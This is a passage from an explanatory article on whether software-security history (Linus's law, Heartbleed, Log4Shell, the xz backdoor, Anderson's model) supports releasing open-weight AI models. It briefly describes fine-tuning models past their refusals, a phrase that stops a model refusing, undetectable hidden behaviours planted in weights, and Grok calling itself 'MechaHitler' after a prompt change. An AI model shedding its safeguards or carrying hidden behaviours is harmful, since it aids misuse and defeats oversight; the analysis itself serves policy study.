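# Software security precedents in the debate over open-weight AI models

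## Open weights and the precedents brought to the debate

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine the model's output for a given input. Since early 2023, AI companies, researchers and governments have disagreed over whether developers should release powerful models this way. Supporters say release spreads the technology beyond a handful of companies and lets outsiders check it. Opponents say release also gives the technology to criminals and hostile states, and that developers cannot undo a release. Supporters in particular have cited the history of software security, where engineers and governments had already argued for decades about source code, bug reports and encryption.

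### What a download contains

A language model's software turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights in a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and turns the result back into text. With different weights, the same software produces different answers. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer works through a vast number of examples and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to what the developer wanted. The think tank CNAS (2023) estimated that training a large general-purpose model cost tens of millions of dollars, and that modifying one afterwards cost a few hundred.

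Most of the best-known models are closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through a service the developer controls. A user or program sends a request over the internet, and the developer's servers compute the answer and send it back. The weights stay with the developer, who can refuse or log requests, suspend accounts, or withdraw the model.

People who download a model can run it themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced two open-weight models. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion weights and runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good home computer can provide. Users can run it without any connection to OpenAI, on medical or financial records that they would rather not send to anyone. They can also compress it, merge it with another model, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples to change its weights and behaviour. They can then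 share the result with other people.

### How open weights differ from open-source software

Open-source software has human-readable source code that anyone may read, change and redistribute. For example, a small open-source login program might have a mistake in the line that compares the password a visitor types with the stored one, so that a blank password also gets the visitor in. Another programmer can read the line, correct the mistake and rebuild the program, and will know exactly why the new version behaves differently.

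OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-20b, the tool that cuts text into the pieces the model processes, and code for running it. It did not publish the training data, which its announcement describes in one sentence as mostly English text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. If the model gives a wrong answer about a drug dose, someone who has downloaded it can look at all 21 billion weights but won't find a line about drug doses, because nobody wrote one. The cause lies somewhere in the data and the training, and the downloader has neither. They can fine-tune the model until the answer changes, but they may never learn why it was wrong. The missing data also limits outside scrutiny generally.

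It is not obvious what the "source code" of a model would be. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) asked whether the training data should count as the source of the weights, or whether the model itself is what people would want in order to modify it, and left both questions open. They also pointed out that a developer who discovers fraudulent material in the data has no simple way to remove it from the finished model short of retraining.

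The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires developers to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers can keep the data itself private (BigDATAwire, 2024). A presentation by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that promotes open-source practice inside organisations, listed Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral among the models that do not comply, and named Pythia and OLMo as examples of open-source AI.

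Meta (2023) called its open-weight model Llama 2 "open source", and DeepSeek (2025) called its R1 model "fully open-source". The label matters because open-source software's reputation for security came from code that people could read.

### What a developer gives up

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart: broader access, easier customisation, local use, no way to rescind access, and weak monitoring. Most of the dispute over safety comes from the last two and from the removal of safeguards, which easy customisation allows.

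Nobody can recall the copies. A developer can delete the weights from its own site and ask Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, to do the same. That stops some new downloads, but the copies already on other people's disks keep working, and their owners can share them. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server that anyone could shut down, as NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) recounts. (NTIA is the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department.)

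A closed model can be withdrawn after release, as happened in 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic an unpublished letter that required export licences before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline. Access to Fable returned on July 1, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, while Mythos stayed limited to approved US institutions. A letter could not have removed copies of a model that people had already downloaded. A regulator might see that as a reason to prefer closed models, but Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* quotes businesses that took the shutdown as a reason to look at open ones.

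Developers also lose sight of what people do with the model. The operator of a closed model can see requests arrive and may notice a pattern of abuse, but a developer receives no data from someone running a private copy. Many people run open-weight models on rented hosting platforms, however, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with those hosts. Large models are also more likely to need commercial data centres, and NTIA observes that this gives legal demands a better chance of working. Neither point helps much with a model that fits on a home computer.

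Safeguards are the training or filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can weaken or remove the refusals that earlier training put there. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models past their refusals, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. A licence that forbids harmful uses is little help, because the people it is aimed at can ignore it.

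Users also get around the safeguards of closed models with cleverly worded requests, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which gives users another way to do so. But the developer of a closed model can respond when it notices. How much this difference matters depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. The difference can also favor open-weight models. A hospital, for example, may choose one because no outside company can watch its use or switch it off.

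### The releases that set off the argument

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model that it offered case by case to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, on March 3, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, and copies spread through online AI communities. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta appeared to be sending takedown requests and that one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub had gone offline. The leak divided opinion between researchers who wanted more people to be able to test such systems for flaws and critics who expected bad actors to manipulate them, according to Guzman (2023) in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*.

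On July 18, 2023, Meta released the weights of Llama 2, free for research and commercial use. On October 30, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which told the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights. The order's definition of such models included those that someone could easily modify to make them dangerous. CNAS attributed that wording to how easily people can remove safeguards with further training.

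NTIA opened the consultation in February 2024 with a request for comment titled *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It received 332 comments and concluded in July that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

Two releases in 2025 changed who was publishing weights. On January 20 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and said it performed on a par with o1, a closed OpenAI model. On August 5 OpenAI, by then best known for closed models, released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. A later presidential order had told agencies to identify actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy and to suspend, revise or rescind them, according to the text CounselStack reproduces.

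In August 2026 the White House told AI companies that its voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models from their Chinese rivals, while some officials were considering restrictions on those models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

### Two kinds of harm

People in this debate use the word "security" for two different things. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps defend public networks and critical infrastructure, separated them in 2024 in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, which sorts harms by the intention of the deployer, meaning whoever runs the model. The deployer intends some harms, such as a cyberattack or the making of sexual images of people without their consent, and wants to avoid others, such as a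 security hole in a model that a power company has installed.

The same flaw can fall on either side of that line. A bank might use an open-weight model to answer customers, and an oddly worded message might make the model ignore its instructions and reveal account details. The bank would want to know about the flaw and would install a repaired version as soon as it could. Security here has its usual software meaning of protecting whoever runs a system from outsiders.

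Suppose a fraudster downloads an open-weight model to write scam messages and finds a phrase that makes it stop refusing. He has no reason to report the flaw, and he has good reason to keep the old copy after the developer publishes a better one. Security in this case means protecting other people from the person who runs the model, and that person controls the machine on which any protection built into the model runs.

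CISA therefore proposed different remedies for accidental and deliberate harm. To help deployers who want to avoid harm, developers can build models to resist common attacks, and can train them on public data or in a publicly verifiable way so that others can check them for hidden flaws. CISA expected malicious users to get around many of the protections, so for deliberate harm it looked largely to filtering training data so that models never acquire certain abilities, supporting victims, and making software that can withstand attacks regardless of the tool used. It also thought that the discussion had focused too much on malicious deployers and that accidental harm deserved equal attention.

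### The three precedents

Linus's law is the programmer Eric Raymond's claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Meta argued similarly that releasing Llama 2 was safer because many developers and researchers could stress-test the model and solve its problems quickly.

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, then publishing it after a fix or a deadline. Supporters of open weights took it to show that outsiders looking for flaws can work with developers, and that knowledge of a flaw can spread without helping only attackers.

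The crypto wars were a dispute, mainly in the 1990s, over US attempts to restrict strong encryption. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* recounts that the government first listed strong encryption as a munition, then moved it to a much looser set of controls in 1996. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, told NTIA that the lesson of such debates was to leave open models unrestricted, since restrictions would slow innovation without reducing the risk.

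Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, granted that open-weight models realise some of the benefits of open-source software but insisted on important distinctions between the two. CISA's division suggests one. Linus's law and coordinated disclosure both describe how people repair software that its users want repaired, as the bank does. The fight over encryption was largely about people who would use the tool to hide wrongdoing, and the lesson supporters drew from it was about whether a government can keep a tool from such people at all. Proof that public scrutiny makes a model more robust for the bank would therefore not establish what happens when the fraudster downloads it.

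## What Linus's law claims and how it has held up in software

Eric Raymond proposed Linus's law in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay he first presented in 1997. He wanted to explain why Linux, an operating system that volunteers had built over the internet, had so few bugs. Small groups usually built software that complex in private and released a new version every six months or less often. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, sometimes released more than one version in a day and relied on users to report and fix problems.

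Raymond first stated the law formally in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, writing that with enough testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". The better-known short version, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", dropped the word "almost". Torvalds had objected to an earlier wording, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is harder.

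Raymond was writing about debugging, and the chapter never mentions security. In his account, users find bugs largely by running the program. Each new user uses it slightly differently, so more users run into more faults, and someone among them will have the skills to work out the cause. An ordinary fault annoys the people it affects, which gives them a reason to report it. A security flaw may cause no trouble until someone looks for it, so the argument for security depends much more on people deliberately studying the code.

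Raymond's evidence was also thin. He reasoned that if the law were false, a system as complex as Linux should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. But Linux was a single successful project, led by someone he called a genius of engineering.

To get from Linus's law to the claim that open software is more secure, five things have to be true:

1. Outsiders can read the program.
2. Skilled people do read it.
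3. Somebody can fix what they find.
4. The fix reaches the people who use the program.
5. Defenders gain more from openness than attackers do.

An open-source licence guarantees only that people may read and change the code. Raymond argued that people would then read it and fix its bugs, and he had little reason to discuss attackers.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that web servers and many other programs use to encrypt their connections. On December 31, 2011, its developers added a feature called heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send a tiny message, claim it was about 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords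 or the server's private encryption key. The fix was a check that discards any request whose stated length is greater than its real length.

The faulty version of OpenSSL came out on March 14, 2012. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found the flaw on March 21, 2014, and the OpenSSL project announced it on April 7, according to *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues. Anyone could have read the code during those two years. The paper estimates that 24 to 55 percent of the encrypted websites among the million most popular were vulnerable when the flaw was announced.

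Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, described the project's finances that month in *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* (2014). Its foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. Most of its income came from contract work for particular customers, and very little of that paid for reviewing or maintaining the code. Only one developer worked on OpenSSL full time, and Marquess thought it needed at least six. Scientific American's *Heartbleed Shows Government Must Lead on Internet Security* called this an "eyeball shortage" and suggested that another million or two dollars for a security audit might well have prevented the flaw. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* reported that Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, still believed in Linus's law but said of such cases that "the eyeballs weren't really looking".

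That explanation is probably too simple. Marquess pointed out that the programmer who wrote the feature had also co-written its technical specification, and that the OpenSSL team had reviewed the code. Academic researchers had also studied OpenSSL closely for years, and any of them would have been proud to find such a flaw. Some skilled people were therefore looking at OpenSSL, though perhaps not at this part of it, and they missed a mistake that can be explained in a paragraph. More money would have improved the odds of catching it, though nobody can say by how much.

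It's also unclear how much openness helped people discover Heartbleed. In *Dan Geer on Heartbleed and Software Monocultures*, Schneier (2014) quotes the security analyst as writing that nobody would have known about the flaw if OpenSSL had not been open source. A commenter on the page asked why people couldn't have found it in a closed program too. The Finnish company Codenomicon discovered the flaw independently on April 2, while improving a product that tests running software by sending it malformed messages, a method that doesn't require the source code. Two days after the announcement, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin objected in *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014) to the claim that open-source software is inherently more secure.

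Durumeric and colleagues found that all the vulnerable sites in the top 500 had installed the fix within 48 hours. Patching stalled among smaller sites after about two weeks, and 3 percent of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months after the announcement. In the network traffic they examined, the researchers found no sign of attacks before the announcement, but attempts began less than a day after it and came from almost 700 sources. When the researchers wrote to the operators of servers that remained vulnerable, patching rose by 47 percent, which suggests that many operators only needed to be told.

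### Log4Shell

Log4j is an open-source library that Java programs use to record events. In 2013 the project accepted a feature that made Log4j act on certain text in the messages it recorded. An attacker could type a specially written line into a login box, for example, and if the program logged what visitors typed, Log4j would fetch code from the attacker's computer and run it. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw, now known as Log4Shell, to the Apache Software Foundation on November 24, 2021, after the code had been public for about eight years.

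The reporting went well, and a US official quoted by CBS News praised the engineer for following good practice. Apache published a fixed version in December, at about the time the public learned of the flaw, and issued further versions that month because the first repair was incomplete. Getting a repaired version onto everyone's machines was slow. Programmers had built Log4j into other libraries, and companies had built those libraries into products, so an organisation could be running it without knowing. It might also have to wait for several suppliers in turn to update their software. According to Lanterman (2022), one person told government investigators that "no one in the industry was sleeping that weekend", because they were trying to repair millions of servers.

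The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that examined major security incidents, investigated the Log4j flaw. In its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the board called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. According to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks on critical infrastructure*, the board knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through Log4j, but it also found no authoritative source on how often attackers had used the flaw, and many organisations didn't record that information. The absence of known attacks is therefore only weak evidence that little happened.

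### The xz backdoor

The Heartbleed and Log4Shell flaws were mistakes, but in 2024 someone deliberately put a flaw into xz, a set of open-source data-compression tools that is part of most Linux systems. A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained xz for years. In late 2021 a person using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. During 2022 other accounts, which investigators later suspected of working with Jia Tan, complained about slow development and pressed Collin to bring in help. Collin replied that he had been unwell and that xz was an unpaid hobby. By 2023 Jia Tan was a maintainer with the authority to publish new versions.

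On February 24, 2024, Jia Tan published a version of xz with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads code from xz, and the backdoor would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on those machines. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as test files. The instructions that activated it were only in the packaged release that Linux distributors download, so someone who read only the repository would not have seen them.

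Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on the PostgreSQL database, caught the backdoor about five weeks later. He noticed that remote logins on a test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz, examined the release, and published his findings on March 29. Distributors withdrew the affected versions before they reached the stable editions of the major Linux systems, which most servers run.

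Both sides of the argument can cite this case. Openness gave an unknown person a way to take control of a widely used program, and an exhausted volunteer was the only real obstacle. It also let Freund, who had no connection to xz, trace a slow login to the malicious code without asking anyone's permission. But he happened to notice the slow login while taking measurements for another reason, and nobody had found the backdoor by reading the code. A slightly more efficient backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

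### Anderson's symmetry result

None of these cases settles whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, tried to answer that question mathematically in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. He showed, to the surprise of people on both sides, that whether a system is open or closed makes no difference in the long run under standard assumptions about how testing improves software.

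Testers find the easy flaws first. After ten minutes they might find a flaw that shows up about once every ten minutes, and rarer flaws take longer. In a large program with many flaws, the chance that the next test reveals a new one falls roughly as K/t, where t is the testing time so far and K depends on the initial quality of the code. Reliability therefore grows in proportion to testing time. For example, if testers have spent 10,000 hours working with the source code, an attacker who also has the source might need about 10,000 hours to find a flaw.

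Now suppose the developer closes the source, and flaws become five times harder to find. The testers' 10,000 hours achieve only what 2,000 hours achieved before, so they leave more flaws behind. Someone with the source could find one of those in about 2,000 hours. But the attacker doesn't have the source either and works five times more slowly, so the search again takes about 10,000 hours. If λ is the factor by which closing the source slows everyone down, the attacker's chance of success per hour is

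(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

and λ cancels. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, an earlier version from 2002, used a factor of seven and got the same answer.

One objection is that a company can let its own testers see the source while keeping it from attackers. In the example, the attacker would then need 50,000 hours. Anderson accepted the arithmetic but thought the advantage would usually be short-lived. A large commercial product might have dozens of inside testers and then tens of thousands of outside ones who never see the source, and the outsiders soon do far more of the testing. His argument is weaker for a product with few outside testers.

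Anderson's proof that open and closed software are equally secure assumes that there are many flaws, that they are independent, that people find them at random, and that developers fix them as soon as they are found. He did not claim that the two are equally secure in practice. He wanted researchers to study what happens when those assumptions fail, and most of the paper is about that.

Fixes take time. Anderson cites an old finding that IBM repaired bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time somebody reported them, and notes that customers may sensibly delay an update that could break a critical system. Meanwhile, attackers can use the published details of a flaw against everyone who hasn't updated. The security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded from this that finding and disclosing flaws could do net harm if a program has a great many unrelated ones, an argument Anderson repeats.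 Repairing one flaw would hardly make such a program harder to attack, but announcing it would make every unrepaired copy easy to attack.

People also choose where to look. Volunteers tend to fix what irritates them, and few want to examine the driver for a smartcard reader, but a hostile government can pay a team to do it. An attacker also needs only one flaw. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours on average to find. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours has only about a one in a thousand chance of having found that particular flaw first. This favours attackers whether the source is open or closed, but it means that defenders of an open program need to put in far more effort than attackers do.

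Other departures from the ideal favour open software. Programmers may write more carefully when they know that strangers will read their work, which lowers K, and users of open software may be more willing and able to report problems. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported security flaws a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and should, on his model, have been correspondingly more reliable. He inferred that better code or better testing compensated for Linux's smaller number of users. The inference is rough, because Windows may also have attracted more people trying to break it.

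### Comparisons of open and closed software

Later researchers looked at larger sets of published flaws. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Guido Schryen, 2011) compared 17 widely used open and closed packages, including browsers, web servers and operating systems, and found no significant difference in how severe their flaws were. How well vendors repaired flaws depended more on their own policies than on whether the source was open. Studies like this count only the flaws that somebody has found and published, so a program with a long list may be badly written or may have had more people looking at it.

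Sam Ransbotham's *An Empirical Analysis of Exploitation Attempts Based on Vulnerabilities in Open Source Software* (2010) used two years of alerts from systems that watch company networks for signs of attack. It found that attackers tried to exploit flaws in open-source software sooner and more often than flaws in closed software. That fits the worry that readable code makes it easier to turn a known flaw into a working attack. But the study counted attempts, which may have failed, and it covered only flaws that were already public, so it cannot show whether open development had prevented or removed other flaws earlier.

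Neither study supports a general claim that open software is safer or more dangerous than closed software. Schryen's finding about vendors suggests that it matters who maintains a program and how seriously they take fixing its flaws.

### Who does the work

After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to collect money from companies that depended on open-source software. The initiative paid for a security audit of OpenSSL and for two people to work on it full time for three years. According to OpenSSL (2023), the project knew this money was temporary and found sponsorship too unstable to support hiring, so since 2020 it had relied mainly on selling support contracts. By August 2023, just over 70 contracts paid for eight people to work full time on engineering, management and administration.

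Even then, a small group wrote most of the code. *Who writes OpenSSL?* (OpenSSL, 2023) counted 1,822 nontrivial changes over the period it examined and found that 20 people with permission to alter the code had written 80 percent of them. Thousands of companies use OpenSSL, but companies can use a library without reviewing its code.

Many other projects had the same problem. The Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere* observed that one person was managing GnuPG, which people use to encrypt email and check that software downloads are genuine, and that "a couple of folks" largely maintained the system that keeps the world's computer clocks in step. The amounts needed were often small. A programmer writing in ACM Queue estimated that a dozen companies could keep a very good developer working full time on a project if each paid that person's invoices. But every company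 benefits whether or not it pays. In 2024, CISA warned of a "tragedy of the commons" and urged software manufacturers to contribute to the open-source projects they use, a principle it extended to open-weight AI models.

AI has started to change how much effort it takes to look for flaws. In January 2026 OpenSSL released fixes for twelve security flaws, and the security company AISLE reported that its AI system had found all twelve. Specialists had been examining OpenSSL closely since Heartbleed, so this is good evidence that such tools can find flaws that human readers miss. At the end of the same month curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because its maintainers were spending too much time on worthless reports, many of them written with AI.

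Tools that make it easier to search code for flaws relieve the shortage of readers that Zemlin and others blamed for Heartbleed, but attackers can use the same tools on the same public code. Maintainers still have to decide which reports are real and write fixes that don't break anything, and users still have to install them. OpenSSL could handle twelve reports at once partly because it had paid staff by then. A single unpaid maintainer, like the one who looked after xz, could also receive help from anyone but would have much less time to check it. Publishing source code lets outsiders examine a program, but whether anyone does so regularly, and whether the flaws they find get fixed, has depended mostly on who was paying for the work.

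## Linus's law applied to model weights

Supporters of open-weight models have used the idea behind Linus's law to argue that a model becomes safer when outsiders can examine it and, more boldly, that open-weight models are safer than closed ones. The second claim is much harder to establish, because a developer who publishes weights gains scrutiny but can no longer withdraw the model or stop anyone from misusing it.

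### Who made the appeal

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made the modest claim in July 2023 that broad access to models would bring in people with a wider range of expertise, who could help identify and counter threats. He said this had already happened in cybersecurity. He also cited the security engineers' maxim that "security through obscurity", or relying on secrecy to keep a system safe, is ineffective and dangerous. His essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), was a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models.

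Much of Howard's argument concerns threats in the world rather than bugs in models. He imagined specialists in bioweapons, fraud and computer security working with the best AI available, which could make society safer even if none of them found a fault in a model. He also quoted Stanford and Princeton researchers, whose point is closer to Linus's law. They wrote that experts in many fields can examine open models, which makes security flaws easier to find and address. Howard called open source "not a silver bullet" and accepted that an open model could never offer the same safety guarantees as a closed one, since anybody could fine-tune it for any purpose.

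The maxim against security through obscurity applies only partly to private model weights. It warns against a lock that is secure only as long as nobody knows how it works. A company that keeps its weights private may be hiding flaws, but it is also preventing people from running the model unsupervised, which is more like keeping the key to a lock than hiding its design.

More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published later in 2023. They included the security writer Bruce Schneier, Meta's Yann LeCun and Brian Behlendorf of the Linux Foundation. The statement claimed that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous", and that people had seen this "time and time again", though it gave no examples. It conceded that malicious people could abuse open models and that ill-equipped deployers could misapply them,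 but said the same was true of proprietary technology. The signatories said they disagreed about how developers should release open-source AI, so a modest claim about scrutiny was probably the most they could all support.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, went further in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 essay that accompanied a new version of the company's Llama model. He compared Llama with Linux, which had started behind the closed versions of Unix and overtaken them, and used the history of open-source software to argue that open models would be safer than the alternatives. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) noted in *Open-Access AI* that he could have made the weaker claim that the benefits of open models outweighed any extra risk.

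In his essay, Zuckerberg divided harm into unintentional and intentional, much as CISA did that month. He used the argument from scrutiny only for unintentional harm, so Linus's law supports only that half of his conclusion. For intentional harm, he argued that governments and large institutions would have more computing power than criminals and could keep them in check if everyone had similar models.

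A year later, Zuckerberg was more cautious. In a July 2025 statement about "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that the company might publish less. Zuckerberg's two positions are compatible if scrutiny makes ordinary models safer but can't make up for the misuse of much more powerful ones. In that case, his 2024 claim holds only for models below some level of ability, and nobody could determine that level from the history of Linux.

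### What outsiders can examine

Raymond expected users to find bugs largely by running a program, and users of a closed model run it too. The most popular closed models have huge numbers of users who complain when something goes wrong. A closed model therefore already gets much of the benefit described by Linus's law.

A researcher who downloads a model can ask it a million questions without asking permission or worrying that the company will suspend her account. She can also keep the same version for years, so that someone else can repeat her tests exactly. Nobel and colleagues accept the analogy with open-source software to the extent that people all over the world can attack an open-weight model, check it for unfair or harmful answers, and publish what they find, which helps other developers too.

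Researchers can also examine the intermediate numbers, called activations, that a model produces while working out an answer. By recording activations over many questions, they can sometimes find a pattern that appears whenever the model deals with a particular subject, and can then alter the pattern to see whether the answer changes. This is the nearest thing to reading a model's code. But programmers read code that other people wrote to be understood, whereas researchers have to work out what each pattern means and may be wrong about it.

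The missing training data limits her further. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that uses the word "delve" too often. The habit may come from training text in formal Nigerian English, where the word is more common. She can do little more than guess if she has only the weights. With the data, she could count how often "delve" appears and where, and train a small model without those passages to see whether the habit goes away.

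Developers have reasons to keep training data private, since publishing it can attract copyright lawsuits and show competitors how they built the model. In October 2023 Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, wrote that the company couldn't share details of the data behind its Mistral 7B model because the field was so competitive. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma quote the message in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026). Mensch was also one of the first people listed under the Mozilla statement. The scrutiny his company allowed did not extend to the data, but he may have seen no conflict, since one can support scrutiny in general without agreeing to every form of it.

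Some faults lie outside the model. Deployers usually add written instructions, known as a system prompt, to whatever the user types. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler" within days of a system prompt change that told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. An outsider who studied only Grok's weights could have missed that change, but xAI publishes its system prompts, so people could read the instruction.

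Nobel and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a woman in a wheelchair as she crosses a road at night. To find out why, investigators would want the training data, to see whether it included enough night scenes and enough people in wheelchairs. They would also want the weights, to test how the system responds to different pedestrians, and the car's logs, which might show that it never detected her or that it detected her but braked too late. A developer who publishes only the weights gives investigators one of these three sources, which might not contain the answer.

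### Correcting a fault

Any programmer could read the check that fixed Heartbleed, see why it worked, and see that nothing else in the program had changed.

Suppose instead that an open-weight model gives dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products. No single line contains the advice, and most of the weights that produce it also affect answers on other subjects. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, in which an engineer writes several hundred questions about cleaning products, pairs each with a safe answer, and trains the model on them. She then tests the model on new questions.

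The model might still have the fault even if it answers the new questions well. It might give the old advice in Portuguese, or when a user asks for it as part of a short story, because the engineer's examples included neither. The training might also have caused new faults, such as refusing to tell a hospital cleaner how to dilute bleach. The engineer can test only for the problems she thinks of.

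Programmers also break things while repairing them and depend on tests. But unlike researchers fine-tuning a model, they can read a change and work out which parts of the program it could affect. Researchers can edit selected weights directly instead of fine-tuning, but they still have to find the right ones and test the result in the same way.

Retraining the model without the bad advice is a more thorough repair, but it requires the data, the training code and a lot of computing power, and usually only the original developer has all three. Nobel and colleagues conclude that a deployer who finds a deep flaw in an open-weight model may have to ask the developer for a fix, much as a customer of a closed model would.

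So the condition that somebody can fix what outsiders find holds only in part. Outsiders can often reduce a bad behaviour enough for a particular use. The bank that runs a customer-service model, for example, can test its new version on the kinds of questions its customers ask. It is much harder for outsiders to repair the model for everyone, because nobody can list everything that everyone will ask. (Whether a repaired version then reaches the people who run the old one is a separate problem.)

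### Pull requests and forks

Open-source projects improve largely through pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared version of a program. The project's maintainers can review, accept or reject them. Nobel and colleagues use the rival chipmakers Intel and AMD as an example. Both write the parts of Linux that support their own chips and send improvements to the main project. They do this to benefit their own products, but everyone else who uses Linux benefits too.

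A fork is a copy of a program that developers maintain separately from the original. Apple built Darwin, the operating system underneath its Mac and iPhone software, from existing open-source code. The option to fork a program also protects users when its maintainers neglect it or take it in a direction users dislike.

Nobel and colleagues argue that weights without data allow neither. They say contributors can't confidently propose an improvement in a pull request without predicting how it will change the model's behaviour, and that they can't predict this unless they can study the training data and experiment with it.

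Reviewing a change to model weights would be at least as hard as contributing one. If an outsider fine-tuned a model the size of gpt-oss-20b and sent it back to the developer, the change could include new values for as many as 21 billion weights. Reading them at one per second would take more than 600 years and would not show the reviewer what the change did. The developer could test the new version, but tests reveal only the faults that testers think to look for. The person who attacked xz had to disguise malicious code as test files so that nobody would recognise it, but someone planting a hidden behaviour in a set of weights would not need to disguise it.

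Changes to weights are also hard to combine. One contributor might correct the advice about cleaning products while another improves the model's Portuguese. Two unrelated changes to a program would probably affect different lines, but these two may alter many of the same weights, and adding them together may damage one or the other.

The argument about forks is weaker. Nobel and colleagues compare a trained model to a cake, which nobody can take apart to recover the exact ingredients and method. They doubt that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could have built something like Llama 3 from Llama 2, because fine-tuning only adjusts the existing model, and a different design would require training from scratch. In their view, this leaves Meta in control of Llama's successors.

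People take open-weight models in directions that the developers never chose. One group produced "badLlama", a version of Meta's model without its safeguards. DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows people to train other models on R1's answers, so a new model with a different design can gain some of R1's abilities without R1's training data. Most software developers would call at least some of these projects forks.

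People who modify an open-weight model can't trace the faults they inherit from it. They also have to repeat their work when the developer publishes a better model, because changes to the old weights don't carry over to the new ones. People who maintain a fork of a program have a similar task, but they can compare the two versions line by line and see where they conflict.

Nobel and colleagues also object in the later article that the organisations behind open-weight models are mostly large companies with their own commercial reasons for openness. By giving Llama away, Meta encouraged outside developers to build tools around it and pressured rivals that charged for access. The article contrasts this with an open-source movement that grew up among academics, hobbyists and volunteers as well as firms.

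On its own, this is a weak objection to the appeal to Linus's law, because self-interested companies can find and fix bugs. The paper cites a 2020 survey in which 48.7 percent of open-source contributors said their employers paid them for the work. Intel and AMD are for-profit companies, and OpenSSL became better maintained once companies paid for it. The important difference is that Intel can send an improvement to Linux and see it appear in the next version, while a company that finds a fault in Llama depends on Meta to train the next model differently.

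### Models with public data

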